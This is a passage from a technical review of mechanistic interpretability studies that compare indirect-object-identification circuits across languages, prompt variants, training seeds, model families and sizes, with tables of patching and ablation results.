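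Franco and colleagues ran a similar comparison in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with 800 prompts and the multilingual model mGPT. Most of the same heads and MLP layers were active in every language, which fits Zhang and colleagues' results for English and Chinese in BLOOM. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, because some signals were specific to one language. In Gemma, they grouped by language but not by name order.

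Circuits were also more alike in more closely related languages. In mGPT, the difference between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with how far apart the languages are in syntax and at 0.88 with how far apart they are in ancestry. But four languages give only six pairs, and three of the four are Romance languages, so the contrast between these and English could account for much of the correlation.

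### Scoring a circuit on other versions of the task

Two circuits can look different and still work equally well, so Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit from one version of IOI also works on another. They used edge attribution patching to find the top 5% of connections for each of seven versions, in GPT-2 Small and in two much larger chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything ablated, and scores above 1 are possible.

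In a three-person version of the task, Mary, John and Sam go to the store, John and Mary give a drink to someone, and the answer is "Sam". In Llama, the circuit from two-person prompts scored 0.90 on those prompts but only 0.57 on three-person ones, while the circuit from three-person prompts scored 0.98 on both. The three-person task therefore seems to need everything the two-person task needs and something more. This is a reason for caution in comparing Mamba's three-person circuit with GPT-2 Small's two-person one.

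Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure when the circuit scored lower than the target version's own circuit by more than sampling error could explain. Among the 21 pairs of IOI versions they compared across the three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 3, in one direction for 14 and in neither for 4. In every model, transfer failed in both directions between ordinary names and labels such as "Person X", though the circuits still kept much of their effect. In Llama, the circuit found on names scored 0.78 on the labels, compared with 0.92 for the labels' own circuit.

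The order of the names mattered more in some models than in others, as Franco and colleagues had also found. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit from prompts with the indirect object first scored 0.52 on prompts with the subject first, compared with 0.85 for the circuit from subject-first prompts. In Qwen, the corresponding scores were 0.86 and 0.90, a difference within sampling error.

A failed transfer does not prove that the model has a second mechanism, because the search for circuits is imprecise. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit from subject-first prompts scored 0.68 on three-person prompts, higher than the 0.56 scored by the circuit from the three-person prompts themselves. The selected connections also vary with the sample, and two circuits from separate halves of the same data shared 58% of their combined connections. For names and labels, the overlap was 30 to 39%, so those circuits differ by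 more than chance.

On other tasks, wording can affect the circuit much less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced how two models rate text on a scale and found that rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data did.

A single circuit can score well on a varied set of prompts even if the model uses more than one mechanism for them. Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts with an unrelated task, continuing a repeated list of names. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for the list task scored −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on the lists. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.63 on both, and almost all of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. The original IOI sentences include both orders of the names, so the 2022 circuit could likewise combine two partly different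 mechanisms.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the wording, researchers would need to test several models on the same set of rewordings. *Beyond Patching* (2026) has such a set for IOI, with 15 paraphrases of each prompt in matched versions for GPT-2 and Pythia.

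## 2026: seeds, model families and sizes compared

He and colleagues gave the same set of IOI prompts to GPT-2 Small and the five Stanford models, which Nanda had proposed as the easiest test. Any differences they found among the six models therefore can't be due to prompt wording.

### Exchanging heads between two prompts

Their test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. If the base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the donor prompt has "Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". They run the model on the base prompt, but at END they give a chosen set of heads the outputs those heads had on the donor prompt. The exchange succeeds if the model then prefers "John". The success rate μ of a set S is the share of prompt pairs on which this happens, and the circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest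 set whose success rate exceeds a threshold τ:

M(τ) = min { |S| : μ(S) > τ }

The rest of the model processes the exchanged outputs as usual. For example, if S-inhibition heads pass on the donor's signal, the name movers redirect their attention even though their own outputs were not exchanged. Circuit size is therefore the smallest number of heads that can carry the answer, which is why it is much smaller than the 26 heads of the 2022 circuit.

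For each model, the researchers picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tested each of the model's 144 heads alone and in every possible pair, so the sizes at a threshold of 0.9 are exact.

| Model | Prefers the right name | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 | Smallest set at 0.9 |
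|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 99.6% | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.42 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.38 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.48 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.31 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.29 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

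GPT-2 Small's three heads are all S-inhibition heads in the 2022 circuit. He and colleagues do not classify the heads in the Stanford models. Each pair has one head in layer 8, where GPT-2 Small has S-inhibition heads, and one in layer 9 or 10, where it has name movers. Judging only by these positions, each pair might consist of one head of each type.

The exact counts depend on the threshold. GPT-2 Small's set and two of the Stanford pairs exceed 0.9 by less than one percentage point, and at 0.95 the counts differ among the Stanford models. The size can also change within one training run, and such a change is only weak evidence about the mechanism. In the last half of training, the best pair in the seed 21 model went from 0.958 down to 0.937 and back up to 0.963, so its circuit size at 0.95 went from two to three and back to two. The model's accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and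 99.2%.

The gap between GPT-2 Small and the Stanford models is more robust. No pair of heads in GPT-2 Small succeeds even half the time, but each Stanford model has exactly one pair that succeeds more than 90% of the time. At any threshold from 0.5 to 0.98, GPT-2 Small needs at least one more head than every Stanford model.

The cause of the gap is less clear. It could be the Stanford models' different training text or their altered attention computation, which divides the scores in each layer by the layer's number, counting from one. It could also be chance, because there is only one OpenAI original. If all six models were random draws from the same population, OpenAI's would have a one-in-six chance of being the odd one out.

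The test also leaves out much of the circuit. Previous token, duplicate token and induction heads act at positions before END, so the exchange does not affect them. The test also does not separate the position signal from the name signal. Changing the repeated name reverses both, so models that rely on different signals could get the same score. Conversely, two heads in one model could share a job that a single head does in another, so a different number of heads does not necessarily mean a different algorithm.

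Small samples also make such counts unreliable. When He et al. set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, estimates from 100 prompts still put at least one set above the threshold 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this happened 16% of the time.

### The order in which the parts form

*Detection Without Suppression*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, suggests that separately trained models share at least one stage in developing the circuit. The study covers 15 training runs from two model families at three sizes, including nine that varied the seed, data order or starting values. In these runs, IOI accuracy fell below chance before it recovered, so for a while the models picked the repeated name more often than the correct one.

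During this dip, a simple classifier could tell from Pythia-160M's internal vector at S2 whether the name was a repeat, with 99% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the model had learned to detect repeats, because the classifier was already about 89% accurate on the untrained model. Patching gives better evidence. Replacing the vector at S2 with one from a prompt without a repeat raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip, so the information at S2 was harmful at that stage. After recovery, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 4.13, which shows that the model then depended on that information.

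In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) report almost the same figures and trace the cause in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At its lowest point, the smallest model chose the right name in 31.7% of prompts, even though it was still getting better at predicting text in general. All nine additional training runs of this model, with different seeds, data orders or starting values, also fell below chance.

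The researchers found a set of heads in each model that favoured the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs at END with averages from prompts with no repeated name raised the logit difference at all three sizes. Feeding the heads the other name at S1 shifted their contribution towards that name, which is good evidence that they copy names.

Head 8.9 later does the most to correct the error in Pythia-160M. Tigges and colleagues had already identified it as a copy suppression head. It gave less than 1% of its attention to S2 during the dip and 85% a thousand training steps later. Dahiya and Blondin then put the head's final weights into the early model, and the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85. Similar transplants of head 12.12 in the 410-million-parameter model and head 11.0 in the 1-billion-parameter model also reversed the preference. The three transplants closed between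 35% and 68% of the gap between the early and final models, so suppression is a large part of the recovery but not all of it.

The dip comes after about 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, during the period when Tigges and colleagues saw name movers appear, so Pythia seems to learn to copy names before it learns which name to leave out.

The evidence from other families is more limited. In two of the Stanford models, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its output on a prompt without a repeat. This raised the logit difference by 1.12 and 1.47 early in training and lowered it by 4.08 and 4.61 at the end. The head whose removal did the most damage at the end differed between the two models, and in each model removing it early in training had almost no effect. In OLMo-1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, patching S2 lowered the logit difference by 5.14 at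 the end of training but raised it by only 0.04 early on. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that these models share a circuit with Pythia, and they did not test whether copying heads cause the early errors in these models.

### Seven instruction-tuned models

He and colleagues also measured circuit size in seven instruction-tuned models. These models have too many heads to test every subset, so the researchers searched for small sets that seemed to work and confirmed them on newly drawn prompt pairs. This gave an upper limit on circuit size. For a lower limit, they ruled out every one-head circuit in all seven models and every two-head circuit in four of them. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

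| Model | Parameters | Heads | Prefers the right name | Circuit size at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.36 billion | 480 | 100.0% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.49 billion | 336 | 99.6% | 3–4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.54 billion | 336 | 99.9% | 3–5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.71 billion | 768 | 99.8% | 2–4 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 2.53 billion | 1,280 | 99.9% | 2–4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.09 billion | 576 | 99.1% | 3–6 |
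| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.62 billion | 784 | 99.5% | 2–7 |

A few heads at END can carry the answer in every model, even Granite, which has 1,280 heads. All seven ranges include three, so the models might all need as many heads as GPT-2 Small, or they might differ. The upper limits are highest in the two largest Qwen models, but a search can more easily miss the smallest set in a large model. He and colleagues do not say what types of head these sets contain, so their results compare the circuit's size across more models, but not its mechanism.

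### Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Xu (2026) makes the boldest claim that models solve IOI differently, in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a relative of OLMo. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token, because each token passes through only 8 of the 64 MLP blocks in each layer.

Xu chose heads by what they attend to. Previous token heads had to show their typical pattern at least 100 times as strongly as uniform attention would, and induction heads at least 50 times. The name movers were the five heads whose attention at END most strongly favoured IO over the subject. The S-inhibition heads were the five that attended most to the subject, among those that attended to it at least twice as much as to IO. Xu then ablated each group and measured how often the model still ranked the right name first among all tokens.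 For the name movers and S-inhibition heads, Xu repeated the test with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover (random heads) | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| S-inhibition (random heads) | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |

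The changes are in percentage points. Xu concludes that the leading head type is the previous token head in Pythia, the S-inhibition head in OLMo and the name mover head in OLMoE. Xu also concludes that a circuit found in one model doesn't carry over to another.

The ranking depends heavily on the measure. OLMoE scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of prompts, but some other word, such as a function word, often scored higher than both. Ablating heads can therefore change its accuracy without affecting its choice between the names. Removing the S-inhibition heads left OLMoE's accuracy almost unchanged, but its logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. By logit difference, the measure most IOI studies use, S-inhibition heads are very important in OLMoE too. Xu notes this and recommends reporting both measures.

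Xu also had no model with a known circuit on which to check the method. The paper excludes GPT-2 Small because a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters preferred the right name in only 57% of prompts, whereas He and colleagues found 99.6% for OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and at least 98.9% for the Stanford models. The 57% probably comes from the GPT-2 in Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which introduces the method. That GPT-2 is a separate model with the same architecture, trained on a web collection called FineWeb-10B. Testing the method on OpenAI's model could have shown whether selecting heads by attention recovers the ones that Wang and colleagues found.

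Ablating Pythia's name movers has only a small effect, which seems to conflict with the path patching by Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy suppression heads account for most of the direct effect on the output. They studied other sizes of Pythia, but the two methods could disagree even on the same model. Path patching freezes the other heads, whereas after an ablation they can compensate, as GPT-2 Small's backup name movers do. The ablation result therefore doesn't show that Pythia's name movers are unimportant.

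Attention is also an imperfect guide to what a head does. Negative name movers attend to IO just as name movers do, so Xu's name mover group could include heads whose opposite effects partly cancel out. Copy suppression heads attend to the subject, so Xu's S-inhibition group could include them. Xu describes OLMo's group as lowering the subject's score. That sounds more like copy suppression than like the S-inhibition heads described in 2022, which act through the name movers. Xu's selection also missed a head that matters, Pythia 1B's 11.0. Dahiya and Blondin found that ablating this head alone lowers the logit difference by 1.59.

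One of Xu's own experiments supports the 2022 account. When Xu ablated Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47, so the repeated name scored slightly higher than the correct one. Xu interprets this as a second, late route to the answer, separate from the one through previous token heads. But the two could be the beginning and end of a single route, since previous token heads in GPT-2 Small feed into the induction heads, which feed into the S-inhibition heads. Ablating induction heads had a tiny effect, which seems to count against a single route, but only three heads in Pythia 1B passed Xu's threshold for induction, and weaker induction heads may have been enough to sustain it.

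The best evidence for a real difference between the models comes from removing the previous token heads, which nearly destroyed Pythia's performance but improved that of OLMo and OLMoE. General damage probably doesn't explain the whole drop in Pythia, because the same ablation did not affect its accuracy on a task about years. OLMo and OLMoE may detect the repeated name with duplicate token heads, which don't need previous token heads. This is a guess, because Xu did not test duplicate token heads on IOI. The comparison with ten random sets also leaves out the previous token heads.

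Xu had only one training run of each of these three models, so even a real difference between them might not be a difference between families. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained six copies of a 51-million-parameter model with different seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In one copy, ablating four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the other five, the method picked out heads in the last three of the eight layers. The Stanford models' pairs, by contrast, all lie in layers 8 to 10. The seed can evidently matter more for some tasks or models than for others.

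### Comparing numbers

A study of another task found agreement within a model family but not between families. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". All six were right at least 98% of the time. In each of four Qwen models, one or two heads seemed to produce the signal that separates "yes" from "no". These heads were 61% to 67% of the way up the model, although the models ranged from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and came from two generations.

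In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was already present before the layers with the most influential heads, and no small group of heads stood out. The researchers therefore did no path patching on these models, though they acknowledge that the models might have a more distributed circuit. They looked for the signal only in the two directions along which the model's vectors varied most, so in the Qwen models it could have been present earlier in another direction. The heads would then have amplified the signal rather than produced it.
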